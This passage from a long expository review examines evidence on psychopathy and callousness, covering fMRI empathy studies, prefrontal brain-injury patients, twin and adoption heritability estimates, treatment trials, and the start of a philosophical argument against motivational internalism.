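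Those regions were less active in the psychopathic offenders than in the others when the men simply watched, but the difference was much smaller when they tried to empathise. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathic offenders can share other people's feelings in this sense, but tend not to do so spontaneously.

Another experiment found something similar for emotional responses in general. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, studied 67 people on probation or parole in New Mexico, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The participants looked at unpleasant pictures and either watched naturally or tried to strengthen or weaken their emotions, without being told how. The high scorers had weaker responses than the others when they watched naturally, but when they tried to feel more, activity rose in several regions involved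 in emotion, as it did in the other groups. The raters had based the scores on interviews alone, without the records that normally help them detect lies, so some participants may have been put in the wrong group.

If people with psychopathy were like the colour-blind man in Cleckley's comparison, trying harder should not have helped. These studies are therefore evidence against a complete inability to respond, but weaker evidence that the offenders could care about anyone. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, calls this kind of interpretation somewhat speculative because Meffert's findings are purely neural. A man could follow the instruction by imagining a blow to his own hand, without feeling any concern for the person in the film.

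In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 prisoners pictures of injuries and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores had typical brain responses when they imagined being hurt themselves. When they imagined someone else being hurt, their responses were unusual, and those with more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy showed less activity in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion. This suggests that asking people to imagine another person's pain does not always produce a typical response.

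Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) write in *Reply* that autistic people can also show relatively normal brain responses of this kind when researchers encourage them to empathise, and abnormal ones otherwise. Yet the autistic boys in Jones and colleagues' study cared about victims as much as other boys did. If both groups show this pattern but only the psychopathic group is callous, not caring must involve more than a weak spontaneous brain response.

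Even so, the difference between "cannot" and "does not by default" matters for how children learn. When the father in Hoffman's example says "Look, she's crying because you pushed her", he directs his son's attention to her distress. If a callous boy can respond to distress once someone points it out, this kind of discipline could still teach him something, although he would need far more reminders than other children. If he can't, it will fail, and Jones and colleagues worry that teaching such boys to recognise emotions could merely make them better manipulators.

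A person who can empathise on request also needs a reason to do it when nobody asks. Most people feel bad without deciding to when they see a child fall off a bicycle. Someone who had to decide might do so in a laboratory, to please a researcher, but never while robbing a shop, when the feeling would get in his way.

### What brain scans show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of which parts of the brain are working harder. Researchers have used it to look for what is missing in psychopathy. Many expected to find an underactive amygdala, because the amygdala helps people learn to associate things with fear and distress. Both Blair's account and Lykken's imply this.

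Fede and colleagues scanned 245 prisoners as they judged whether wrongs such as stealing were acceptable. Those with psychopathy were more likely to say they were. This tendency was related to lifestyle and antisocial traits but not to interpersonal and affective ones, which is surprising if a lack of feeling is what distorts moral judgment.

In the scans, activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain's midline, differed less between wrong and acceptable acts in high scorers than in low scorers. High scorers also showed less activity in two other regions when they judged controversial matters such as euthanasia. Activity in the amygdala was unrelated to psychopathy. Fede and colleagues suggest this may be because the task made everyone attend to the moral question, which is what Newman's account would predict. It may also be because reading the word "murder"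 upsets very few people. The anterior cingulate is involved in pain, detecting errors and controlling attention, among other things, so we cannot tell from the scans what the high scorers were failing to do, if anything.

Meta-analyses of brain activity in psychopathy contradict one another. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) combined 25 studies using a different method from Poeppl and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis and replicated none of its findings. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (Lenzen, Donges and colleagues, 2021) analysed 45 experimental comparisons concerning morality, empathy and theory of mind. The table shows whether each meta-analysis found more or less activity in people with psychopathic traits.

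| Region | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right amygdala | less | more | less |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | less | more | less |
| Insula and nearby frontal cortex | more | no consistent difference | more |
| Dorsal anterior cingulate | no consistent difference | less | no consistent difference |

The agreement between the 2019 and 2021 findings is less reassuring than it looks, because Lenzen and colleagues included only experiments already in the 2019 meta-analysis and so partly counted the same evidence twice. They describe their own results as preliminary. Deming and Koenigs combined tasks as different as recognising faces, telling lies and looking at pictures of drugs. People with psychopathy might well have an underactive amygdala in some of these tasks and an overactive one in others.

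Researchers may also have reached a misleading consensus because many of them searched only part of the brain. Deming and Koenigs found 68 studies that examined only regions chosen in advance, compared with 50 that searched the whole brain. A team that looks only at the amygdala can't discover that the important difference is somewhere else. Deming and Koenigs left out those 68 studies because their method requires every study to have searched the same space, so their result doesn't cover all the evidence. They conclude that no current theory of the brain in psychopathy accounts for their findings.

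Even a consistent difference between groups would be weak evidence about any one person. Suppose the amygdala's response to other people's pain were, on average, half a standard deviation weaker in psychopathic prisoners than in other prisoners. If responses in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, about 31% of the psychopathic prisoners would respond more strongly than the average non-psychopathic prisoner. If the groups were equal in size, a court that classified prisoners using the midpoint between the two averages would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

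A group average can also fail to match any individual in the group. If psychopathic offenders respond on average half as strongly as others to someone's pain, each of them may have half the usual response, or half of them may respond normally and the rest not at all. In the second case, some offenders could be unable to care while others just don't care by default. Researchers could begin to find out by testing the same people repeatedly, with and without an instruction to empathise, and checking whether the same ones fail to respond each time.

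## Brain injuries early and late in life

Brain injuries at different ages offer a way to test whether a lack of feeling keeps people from learning moral norms or only from acting on norms they have learned. Brain scans of adults with psychopathy can't show which is true. A man who loses much of his capacity for feeling at 35 has already had a moral education, while a girl who loses it at 15 months has to learn right from wrong without it. If people need feeling only to act on norms, both should know right from wrong but behave badly. If they also need it to learn norms, the girl should grow up knowing less about right and wrong than the man.

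Most of the relevant patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, point out that this region is loosely defined and has no agreed borders. The damage usually comes from tumour surgery, a burst aneurysm, a stroke or a blow to the head, so the injury varies from patient to patient.

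### The accountant who kept his knowledge

The best-known patient is a man known as EVR. He managed the accounts of a home-building firm and, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, was happily married with two children and a leader in his community. When he was 35, surgery to remove a tumour left the region damaged on both sides. He became so disorganised that he lost his job. He then went bankrupt in an unwise business venture, his marriage ended, he took up briefly with a disreputable partner, and finally moved in with his parents. His measured intelligence was still superior, and some people suspected him of faking.

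Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the case in 1985 and called the condition "acquired sociopathy". *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* relates that they contrasted EVR with people who have had psychopathy since childhood and who, in their words, "never learn socially acceptable patterns of behavior". EVR had learned such patterns and followed them for most of his life. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested his social and moral knowledge and found it intact. He could solve social problems an examiner described to him, even though he handled his own badly. The philosopher Adina Roskies has used patients like him as evidence against motivational internalism.

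EVR's troubles, however, came mostly from imprudence rather than wickedness. Greene and Haidt (2002) note that such patients are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. His injury may have affected his decisions in general, as the Iowa Gambling Task suggests. In this game, which doesn't affect anyone else's welfare, players choose cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay $100 a card, but every ten cards also bring losses totaling $1,250, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 a card, but every ten cards bring losses of $250, for a net gain of $250. Healthy people gradually come to prefer the winning decks, and their palms begin to sweat before they reach for a losing one. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the losing decks and do not sweat beforehand.

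These patients also may not keep all their social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage higher up and to the side of the frontal lobe, and 23 healthy people. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the healthy group at interpreting emotions expressed without words. An examiner who describes a problem to EVR tells him that somebody is angry, but at a party he would have to notice the anger himself.

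### Moral dilemmas after adult damage

Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six people who had suffered ventromedial damage as adults in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). The patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A psychologist who did not know the hypotheses used interviews and relatives' reports to rate each patient's empathy, embarrassment and guilt from 0 (normal) to 3 (severely impaired). Five of the six received the most severe rating for all three. The researchers compared the patients with 12 healthy people and 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain.

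Everyone answered questions about 50 imaginary situations, 21 of which involved a "personal" harm like pushing someone off a footbridge. Eight of the 21 were easy, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. All six patients rejected all eight acts, as nearly everyone else did. The other 13 were hard, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The patients were more willing to act in these cases, and their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. For example, if healthy people said yes 40% of the time, the patients would say yes about 76% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly on impersonal dilemmas or on questions unrelated to morality.

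Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were relying on explicit norms that they still knew. A norm against harming people is enough to settle whether to abandon a baby. In the smothering case, that norm conflicts with one in favour of saving as many people as possible, and most people's feelings decide between the two. If this is right, people with hardly any guilt or empathy can still apply norms to new cases. However, the questions took the form "Would you…?", so they were about choices, as were the questions that Cima and colleagues put to psychopathic offenders. The patients could say they would keep the baby without having to give anything up.

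"Lack of feeling" also describes these patients too broadly. In the ultimatum game, where players can refuse a share of real money, the patients turned down unfair offers more often than other people did. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that altered emotion alone is too simple to explain both this and their answers to the dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues had already offered a more complicated account, in which patients who feel little for others can still lose their tempers when somebody frustrates them. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the feeling that matters here is concern for others.

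Prefrontal damage also changes some ordinary moral judgments. *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) found unusual judgments of attempted murder, which involves no dilemma. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage tend to judge acts by their results and neglect what the person intended. If Grace stirs what she believes is poison into her friend's coffee and it turns out to be sugar, they would be inclined to excuse her. Psychopathic prisoners judged such failed attempts as harshly as other prisoners did, so adult brain damage is at best a partial model of psychopathy.

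### Dementia late in life

Frontotemporal dementia gradually damages the front and sides of the brain, starting at about age 58 on average. Patients with the behavioural variant lose empathy and restraint. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* cites estimates that between 37% and 91% of them behave antisocially.

Many people with frontotemporal dementia can still state the rules they break. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, describes a study that compared 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew moral norms and could judge impersonal dilemmas, but those with frontotemporal dementia had trouble with quick, emotional moral judgments.

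These patients resemble EVR, but they may break rules because they can't stop themselves. *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, a case report, says they may understand what they are doing and occasionally admit it was wrong. It attributes their conduct to damaged circuits for inhibition. Someone who cares that shoplifting is wrong but can't resist stealing a bar of chocolate is closer to Dora than to Carl.

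Their judgment does not always survive either. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients more often accepted harmful acts even in easy personal cases, the kind that all six of Koenigs and colleagues' patients had rejected. Those who accepted more of these acts tended to have trouble processing emotion in faces. The disease spreads well beyond one brain region, so this may reflect wider damage. In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) questioned whether such choices come from missing emotion and examined how patients explained them. The systematic review also describes a study of seven patients and seven healthy people in which the patients expressed more positive emotions than negative ones, so their feelings may have changed rather than disappeared.

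### Two people injured as babies

Greene and Haidt contrast EVR with two young adults whom Steven Anderson and his colleagues described in 1999. One was a woman of 20 who was run over at 15 months old and seemed to recover within days. When she was three, her parents noticed that punishment had little effect on her. She later stole from her family, shoplifted, lied constantly and attacked people. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The other was a man of 23. Surgeons had removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He had explosive outbursts, ran up debts, stole clumsily and neglected his child. Neither expressed guilt.

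Both had grown up in stable, middle-class homes with attentive parents, and their siblings were well behaved. Their basic abilities were normal. On a reading test, for instance, the woman scored higher than 86% of people and the man higher than 63%. Like patients injured as adults, they kept choosing the bad decks in the gambling task.

Unlike EVR, they also did badly when they only had to talk about morals. When asked about Kohlberg's story of a man who steals a drug for his wife, they focused mainly on how to avoid punishment, which is a stage of reasoning typical of ten-year-olds. They thought of few ways to resolve a quarrel and seldom mentioned the likely consequences of an act. One test involved receiving too much money by mistake, much like the case Ann cannot handle. Anderson and his colleagues concluded that the two might never have acquired the social knowledge that EVR retained.

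This is the most direct evidence that people need feeling to learn morals, but Kohlberg's test does not cleanly separate knowing from caring. Someone who knows that theft is wrong but doesn't care might still talk about prison because prison is what interests him. EVR may have kept performing better because he had spent decades giving the reasons other people expect. The shortage of ideas about how to settle a quarrel is harder to explain this way.

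The resemblance to psychopathy was also imperfect. The two patients' aggression was impulsive rather than aimed at getting something, and their attempts to cover up what they had done were as transparent as a small child's.

Other early cases are broadly similar. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* traces the first well-studied one to a 1948 report by Ackerly and Benton on a young man who had compulsively stolen cars. Researchers at Iowa later assessed all seven people in their registry whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before about age five. Five had serious social problems despite largely normal intelligence, and a sixth had social problems along with broader mental impairments. The seventh had no significant social or mental impairment. Early damage evidently makes moral learning much harder but doesn't always prevent it.

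### Eight people injured before adulthood

Bradley Taber-Thomas and his colleagues (2014) repeated the dilemma experiment with a larger group. *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer* (Ulu, 2014) reports that they tested eight people who had suffered ventromedial damage by age 16 and nine with early damage elsewhere. For comparison, they reused the answers that Koenigs and colleagues had collected from six adult patients and 12 healthy people. This time they separated acts that serve only oneself from acts that help others. The table shows how often each group of patients with ventromedial damage accepted the acts, relative to people without it.

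| Type of act | Example | Damage in adulthood | Damage by age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | harming an annoying boss | about as often | more often |
| Helpful, at little cost | lying to save others from injury | about as often | about as often |
| Helpful, at terrible cost | smothering a baby to save a group | more often | more often |

The early group's answers about lying to protect others suggest that they gave some weight to other people's welfare, but they had trouble balancing it against their own interests. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014), people injured before the age of five accepted selfish acts most often, followed by those injured at school age. Those injured as adults accepted them about as rarely as healthy people. The researchers suggest that a child normally learns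 to find selfish acts unpleasant from how others react, for instance when she grabs a toy. Blair's account of psychopathy starts from the same kind of episode. Taber-Thomas and his colleagues also reanalysed data on prisoners and found that those with psychopathy accepted selfish acts more often than other prisoners.

The progression with age is consistent with the idea that feeling helps people acquire moral standards and matters less for keeping them. But splitting eight patients by age leaves only a handful in each group. The adult comparison group is also small. Even if all six adult patients rejected every selfish act, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such patients who would accept some selfish acts would reach 46%.

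The questions again took the form "Would you…?". One person with early damage said it would be fine to lie on a résumé, but he may have known that most people disagree. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people need feeling to adopt norms as their own than that they need it to learn what the norms are. Only the tests of Anderson's two patients bear directly on the second claim.

### Other ways to explain the difference

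The early patients may have failed to learn morals because they learned poorly from all kinds of rewards and punishments. Their results in the gambling task, their debts and the woman's indifference to punishment at age three all fit this. On this view, as in Lykken's low-fear account of psychopathy, a child needs only an ordinary response to bad outcomes to learn morals, not sympathy.

Lost schooling seems a less likely explanation, since both of Anderson's patients read well. But children also learn norms from one another, and the woman had few friends. If her behaviour drove other children away, she would have missed many of the quarrels and reconciliations that teach these norms, and the injury would have caused her ignorance indirectly.

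Early damage may also disrupt more of the brain. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* discusses the possibility that distant regions need the ventromedial cortex to develop normally. One child injured the left prefrontal cortex at seven and later had abnormal blood flow on both sides. A baby and an adult with identical injuries could therefore end up with very different brains. The visible injuries also differed, and the man's reached well beyond the ventromedial region. Anderson and his colleagues partly dealt with this by choosing six adult patients whose combined injuries covered all the areas damaged in the two early cases and more.

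Selection bias is another worry, because people who recover fully from a childhood injury have little reason to see a neurologist twenty years later, while those who get into trouble are more likely to become case studies. Assessing everyone in a registry reduces this bias, but only if the registry includes the people who did well.

Finally, EVR had some thirty years of practice before his operation, and well-rehearsed knowledge may survive almost any local injury. Comparing early and late damage therefore can't separate the effect of having had normal feelings from the effect of practice. Researchers could separate them by teaching adult patients invented norms, as Nichols and his colleagues did with healthy people. If feeling is necessary for learning norms, patients like EVR should have trouble learning the new ones, even if they remember the old ones well.

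## Twin, adoption and treatment studies of callousness

Most callous children have never had a brain injury. Researchers study why they care less than other children by comparing twins and by following children raised apart from their biological parents. Treatment trials test whether people who are already callous can come to care more.

### How twins yield a heritability figure

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are the most likely reason.

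Twin researchers divide the differences between people into three parts, which *The p factor*, a study of behaviour problems in childhood, describes. *A* is the part that goes with genes. *C* is the shared environment, meaning whatever else makes twins in one family alike. *E* is everything that makes them differ, such as having separate friends, and it includes errors of measurement. If *i* is the correlation between identical twins and *f* the correlation between fraternal twins, then:

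*i* = *A* + *C*

*f* = *A*/2 + *C*

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives *i* − *f* = *A*/2, which leads to the formulas of the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

*A* = 2(*i* − *f*)

*C* = 2*f* − *i*

*E* = 1 − *i*

Suppose callousness scores correlate at 0.70 in identical twins and 0.40 in fraternal twins. Heritability (*A*) is then 2 × (0.70 − 0.40), or 60%. The shared environment accounts for (2 × 0.40) − 0.70, or 10%, and everything else accounts for the remaining 30%.

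These formulas magnify small errors. A teacher who can't tell two identical twin girls apart may give them the same score. If that raised the correlation from a true value of 0.65 to the measured 0.70, heritability would be 50%. The formulas will underestimate heritability if callous people tend to have children with each other, because fraternal twins will then share more than half of the relevant genes.

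Heritability concerns differences between people, so it cannot show that traits all humans share are hardwired. High heritability also does not mean that a trait is hard to change. If a new kind of teaching lowered every child's callousness score by ten points, the twin correlations and the heritability would stay the same.

### Callousness in twins

The psychologist Essi Viding and her colleagues published the best-known estimate of the heritability of callousness in 2005. They used teachers' ratings of seven-year-olds in the Twins Early Development Study, a large British project that *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds* also draws on. They selected the most callous children and measured how much closer to the average their twins scored. Suppose the most callous children score two standard deviations above average, their identical twins 1.5 and their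 fraternal twins 0.9. The identical twins are then 75% as far above average as the most callous children, and the fraternal twins 45%. Doubling the difference between these percentages gives a heritability of 60%. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* gives the study's actual figure as 67%. This figure applies to the difference between very callous children and the average child, and differences among ordinary children may have other causes.

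Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, analysed mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins from the same project, made when the twins were between seven and 16. Heritability was 76.5% for the twins' starting level of callousness and 43.6% for how it changed as they grew up. The 76.5% looks higher partly because the researchers combined ratings from four ages, which removes much of the measurement error. For example, if genes account for 60% of the differences in a single rating and error accounts for another 20%, genes account for 75% of the differences that remain once the error is removed.

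Heritability estimates from other samples vary widely. In a study of nine- and ten-year-olds, the heritability of callous and manipulative traits together was 64% in boys and 49% in girls. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* gives a range of 42% to 68% across nine publications on callous-unemotional traits, and *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups* cites estimates as low as 36%. Genes clearly matter, but *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth*, a 2021 review, repeats Viding's statement that researchers have not linked any particular gene to the development of psychopathy. The heritability estimates don't help to decide whether psychopathy is an evolved strategy, since many disorders are highly heritable too.

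Most twin studies of adolescents and adults find that the shared environment has little or no effect on psychopathic traits, although the study of five-year-olds found that it mattered. Parents can still make a difference when *C* is small. If a father is warmer to one twin than to the other, the effect counts as *E*. If both twins receive warmth but it affects only children with certain genes, Falconer's formulas count its effect as genetic.

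Comparing identical twins with each other avoids part of this problem, because genes can't explain why one is more callous than the other. In *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018) use such comparisons to argue that how parents treat each twin affects how callous that twin becomes. An earlier study of the same kind found little evidence that harsh parenting makes children callous. Even a clear association wouldn't show which came first, because the more callous twin may provoke harsher treatment.

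### Moral values in twins

Researchers have also looked for genetic influences on what people value. Many use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concern for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2017, the political scientist Kevin Smith and his colleagues reported little evidence that these concerns are heritable, but Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates later reported that they are.

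The questionnaire may partly explain the conflict. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) found in five studies with 11,496 people that the answers did not fit the five foundations. Concern for harm and fairness held together well, but loyalty to clan and loyalty to country were separate, as were purity and sanctity. A scale that combines separate values does not measure any of them well. If half of the variation in a score is noise, a value that is 60% heritable will appear to be only 30% heritable.

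Neither high nor low heritability of moral values would be much evidence for or against moral nativism. An innate concern for fairness would have no heritability if everyone shared it equally. Values learned entirely from others could still be highly heritable, if genes that make some people timid or sociable affect which values they adopt.

Other questionnaires come closer to measuring motivation. *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients* distinguishes three kinds of altruism by who receives the help, and reports that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in all three. The estimated effects of the shared environment were too small to distinguish from zero. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* separates a principled concern with justice from an opportunistic one, and reports that both are heritable. Someone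 with an opportunistic concern could complain about unfairness to himself without minding unfairness to anyone else.

### Children adopted soon after birth

Callous parents tend to have callous children. Dotterer, Burt and colleagues found that parents with more callous and manipulative traits were harsher and less warm, and that their adolescent twin children were more callous (*Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, 2021). Thomson and James followed 99 adolescents with conduct disorder for a year and found that mothers' psychopathic traits predicted the adolescents' callousness (*Maternal psychopathic traits prospectively predict youth callous-unemotional traits*, 2026). But these parents supplied both the genes and the home, as did the parents in Kochanska's studies of ordinary families.

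Hyde and colleagues (2016), in *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors*, separated inherited from non-inherited influences by studying 561 adopted children, half of whom had left their biological mothers within two days of birth. The biological mothers answered questions about their own antisocial behaviour, and the researchers used the ten most serious items. When the children were 27 months old, their adoptive mothers rated the children's callousness on five items, such as showing no guilt after misbehaving.

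A biological mother's antisocial behaviour predicted callousness in the child she had not raised. The association was weak, with the child's callousness only 0.16 of a standard deviation higher for each standard deviation increase in the mother's antisocial behaviour. Her behaviour did not predict whether the child was defiant or had trouble paying attention.

Hyde and colleagues also filmed adoptive mothers during a three-minute tidying task when the children were 18 months old, and counted how often they said things like "good job". Children whose mothers praised them more were less callous nine months later, even after the researchers adjusted for callousness at 18 months. Praise also weakened the link between the biological mother's antisocial behaviour and the child's callousness. One standard deviation more antisocial behaviour in the biological mother went with 0.24 of a standard deviation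 more callousness when the adoptive mother gave little praise, but only 0.01 when she gave a lot.

This is better evidence that upbringing matters than any study of families who share genes, but it is weaker than evidence from an experiment. A mother who often praises her child may also describe him more kindly on a questionnaire. Toddlers who are easy to praise may have received more praise, although adjusting for earlier callousness partly deals with that. A biological mother can also affect her child before birth, for instance by drinking, and adjusting for complications of pregnancy and birth may not remove this influence.

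The protective effect of praise needs checking in other families. The figure of 0.24 is only about twice its standard error, and many of the adoptive families were well off. *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016) reports that fearless biological mothers had more fearless and more callous children, and that positive parenting weakened this link too, but it covers the same families, so it is not an independent replication. Five items about two-year-olds also can't show who will be callous at 20, since many toddlers show little guilt.

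### Treating adults and adolescents

If warm parenting can make toddlers less callous, treatment might do the same for older people. But researchers usually measure whether treated offenders commit new crimes. A man can stop offending because he is tired of prison, so committing fewer crimes would not show that he has moved from Ben's position to Dora's.

The most famous study, *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992), examined a programme at a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Canada. Patients in this therapeutic community largely treated one another, with up to 80 hours of group therapy a week. The programme was meant to foster empathy and responsibility for the other patients. The study followed 176 patients who had spent at least two years in the programme and compared them with untreated offenders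 of similar age, criminal history and offence, most of whom had gone to prison.

Over an average follow-up of more than ten years, treated offenders without psychopathy were less likely than untreated ones to commit another violent crime, but treatment was linked to more violent reoffending among those with psychopathy. The therapy may have taught offenders with psychopathy to read other people's feelings, and they may have used this skill to exploit people, as Jones and colleagues feared might happen with callous boys. They may also have learned from one another, since the patients largely ran the programme.

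Rice and colleagues did not assign anyone to treatment at random, and *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Violence* (2002) points out that they evaluated the programme retrospectively. Patients in a psychiatric hospital may have been more dangerous than prisoners with similar records. That alone wouldn't explain why the treated patients without psychopathy did better than the prisoners, so the opposite results for patients with and without psychopathy are hard to dismiss entirely. But the study measured crime, so it can't show whether or how the therapy changed anyone's concern for others.

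Ogloff, Wong and Greenwood studied 80 male offenders in another therapeutic community (*Treating Criminal Psychopaths in a Therapeutic Community Program*, 1990). Those with psychopathy improved less, were less motivated and left earlier. This was not a randomised trial either, and offenders who left early had less time to improve.

Results with adolescents look more hopeful. The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin gives intensive treatment to violent young offenders. In a 2006 study, Michael Caldwell and his colleagues followed youths with high psychopathy scores for two years. Those who had received the usual treatment in youth prisons were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence as those treated at Mendota. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but they had not assigned the youths at random. The lower rate of violence is also not evidence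 that the youths treated at Mendota felt more for their victims.

*Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct* lists a residential programme for 248 young offenders in which behaviour improved equally in those with high and low callousness. In another programme it lists, which diverted young offenders from the courts, the callous ones failed more often and were more often rearrested within a year. According to *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits*, most treatment research concerns children under 12, and the few studies that include adolescents often lack rigorous designs.

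### Training parents

*Treatment of childhood disruptive behavior disorders and callous-unemotional traits* (Perlstein, Fair and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 studies with 9,405 children and adolescents. Some were randomised trials, but others had no comparison group. Disruptive behaviour fell by about the same amount in callous children (1.08 standard deviations) as in others (1.01). The callous children behaved worse before treatment and were still 0.73 standard deviations worse after it.

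Treatment had much less effect on callousness itself. The average reduction was 0.09 of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.20, so treatment may not have reduced callousness at all. In studies of treatments that involved parents, the average reduction was 0.21 (0.06 to 0.35). If callousness scores follow a bell curve, a reduction of that size would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

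Even this small effect could come partly from how researchers measured it. Parents who have spent months in training probably hope to see a kinder child, and parents' ratings did show a significant reduction. But the studies that Perlstein and colleagues rated as higher in quality found a reduction of 0.26, the opposite of what one would expect if careless research alone produced the effect.

Some psychologists have tried to get better results by adapting parent training to callous children. Kimonis, Fleming and colleagues (2018), in *Parent-Child Interaction Therapy Adapted for Preschoolers with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, started from a standard treatment in which a therapist watches through a one-way mirror and coaches the parent through an earpiece. Parents first learn to play with the child and praise him, then to use time-out consistently when he disobeys.

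Callous children seem to mind time-out less than others do, as Lykken's low-fear account would predict. In one earlier study, parents of callous boys found time-out less effective than other parents did, but found rewards just as effective as other parents did. Kimonis and colleagues therefore made three changes. They coached parents to be warmer and more affectionate, and added tokens that children could earn by obeying and being kind. They also added seven sessions in which parents used stories and role play to teach children to notice and respond to distress.

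In a trial with 23 families, parents reported that their children behaved better, were less callous and had more empathy, with changes of 0.7 to 2 standard deviations. These effects are large, but the trial had no comparison group. Many of the children would have improved anyway, because parents usually seek help when a child's problems are at their worst.

Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2022), in *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits*, ran a randomised trial with 43 families of callous children aged three to seven. About half received parent training adapted for such children, and the rest received the standard version. During treatment, conduct improved and callousness fell in both groups, with no reliable difference between them. Over the next three months, the number of behaviour problems that bothered parents rose again after the standard training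 but not after the adapted version.

The table shows the percentage of children who had reliably improved by then, meaning their scores had changed by more than measurement error would normally explain. It covers only families who completed treatment.

| Parents' ratings | Standard | Adapted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of behaviour problems | 71% | 88% | 79% |
| Number of behaviour problems | 53% | 88% | 70% |
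| Callous-unemotional traits | 27% | 29% | 28% |
| Affective empathy | 19% | 7% | 13% |

Most children behaved better, but few became less callous or felt more for others. A poor empathy questionnaire is unlikely to explain the gap, because its items correlated with one another almost as well as the conduct items did. The difference in empathy between the treatments means little, because it comes from three children in one group and one in the other, and the standard group started with less empathy. Every family received some treatment, so randomisation can show only which version worked better, not how much the children would have changed without treatment.

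A larger randomised trial had a better result for empathy. Dadds and his colleagues (2012) gave standard training to the parents of 195 children aged six to 16, and added lessons in recognising emotions for some of the parents and their children. Among the callous children, those who had the lessons gained more empathy and behaved better than those who did not. Yet according to Fleming and colleagues, the children did not behave better because they had become better at recognising emotions or gained affective empathy. The lessons may have worked in some other way, perhaps by getting parents and children to talk more. In a later trial with 40 younger children, Dadds and his colleagues encouraged parents and children to look each other in the eye. The parents became warmer, but the children's conduct and callousness improved no more than when parents had simply learned to play with them.

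Rewards could explain why conduct improves so much more than empathy. A boy who comforts his sister to earn a token is like the man who returns wallets for the reward, and he has not internalised anything. He might still come to care about her indirectly. A boy who fights less at home will probably get more affection from his parents, and Hyde and colleagues' results suggest that a child who receives more praise may become less callous. Fleming and colleagues followed the families for only three months after treatment, which may be too short for that to happen.

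## Philosophical arguments and surveys on judging without being moved

Treatment usually changes how callous children behave more than how much they care. Philosophers ask whether someone like Carl could sincerely think an act wrong and still have no motivation to avoid it. Internalists say this is impossible, and their opponents often cite psychopathy as a counterexample.

1. If internalism is true, a sincere judgment that an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation not to do it.
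2. Some people with psychopathy sincerely judge that hurting others is wrong.
3. This judgment gives them no motivation at all.
4. So internalism is false.

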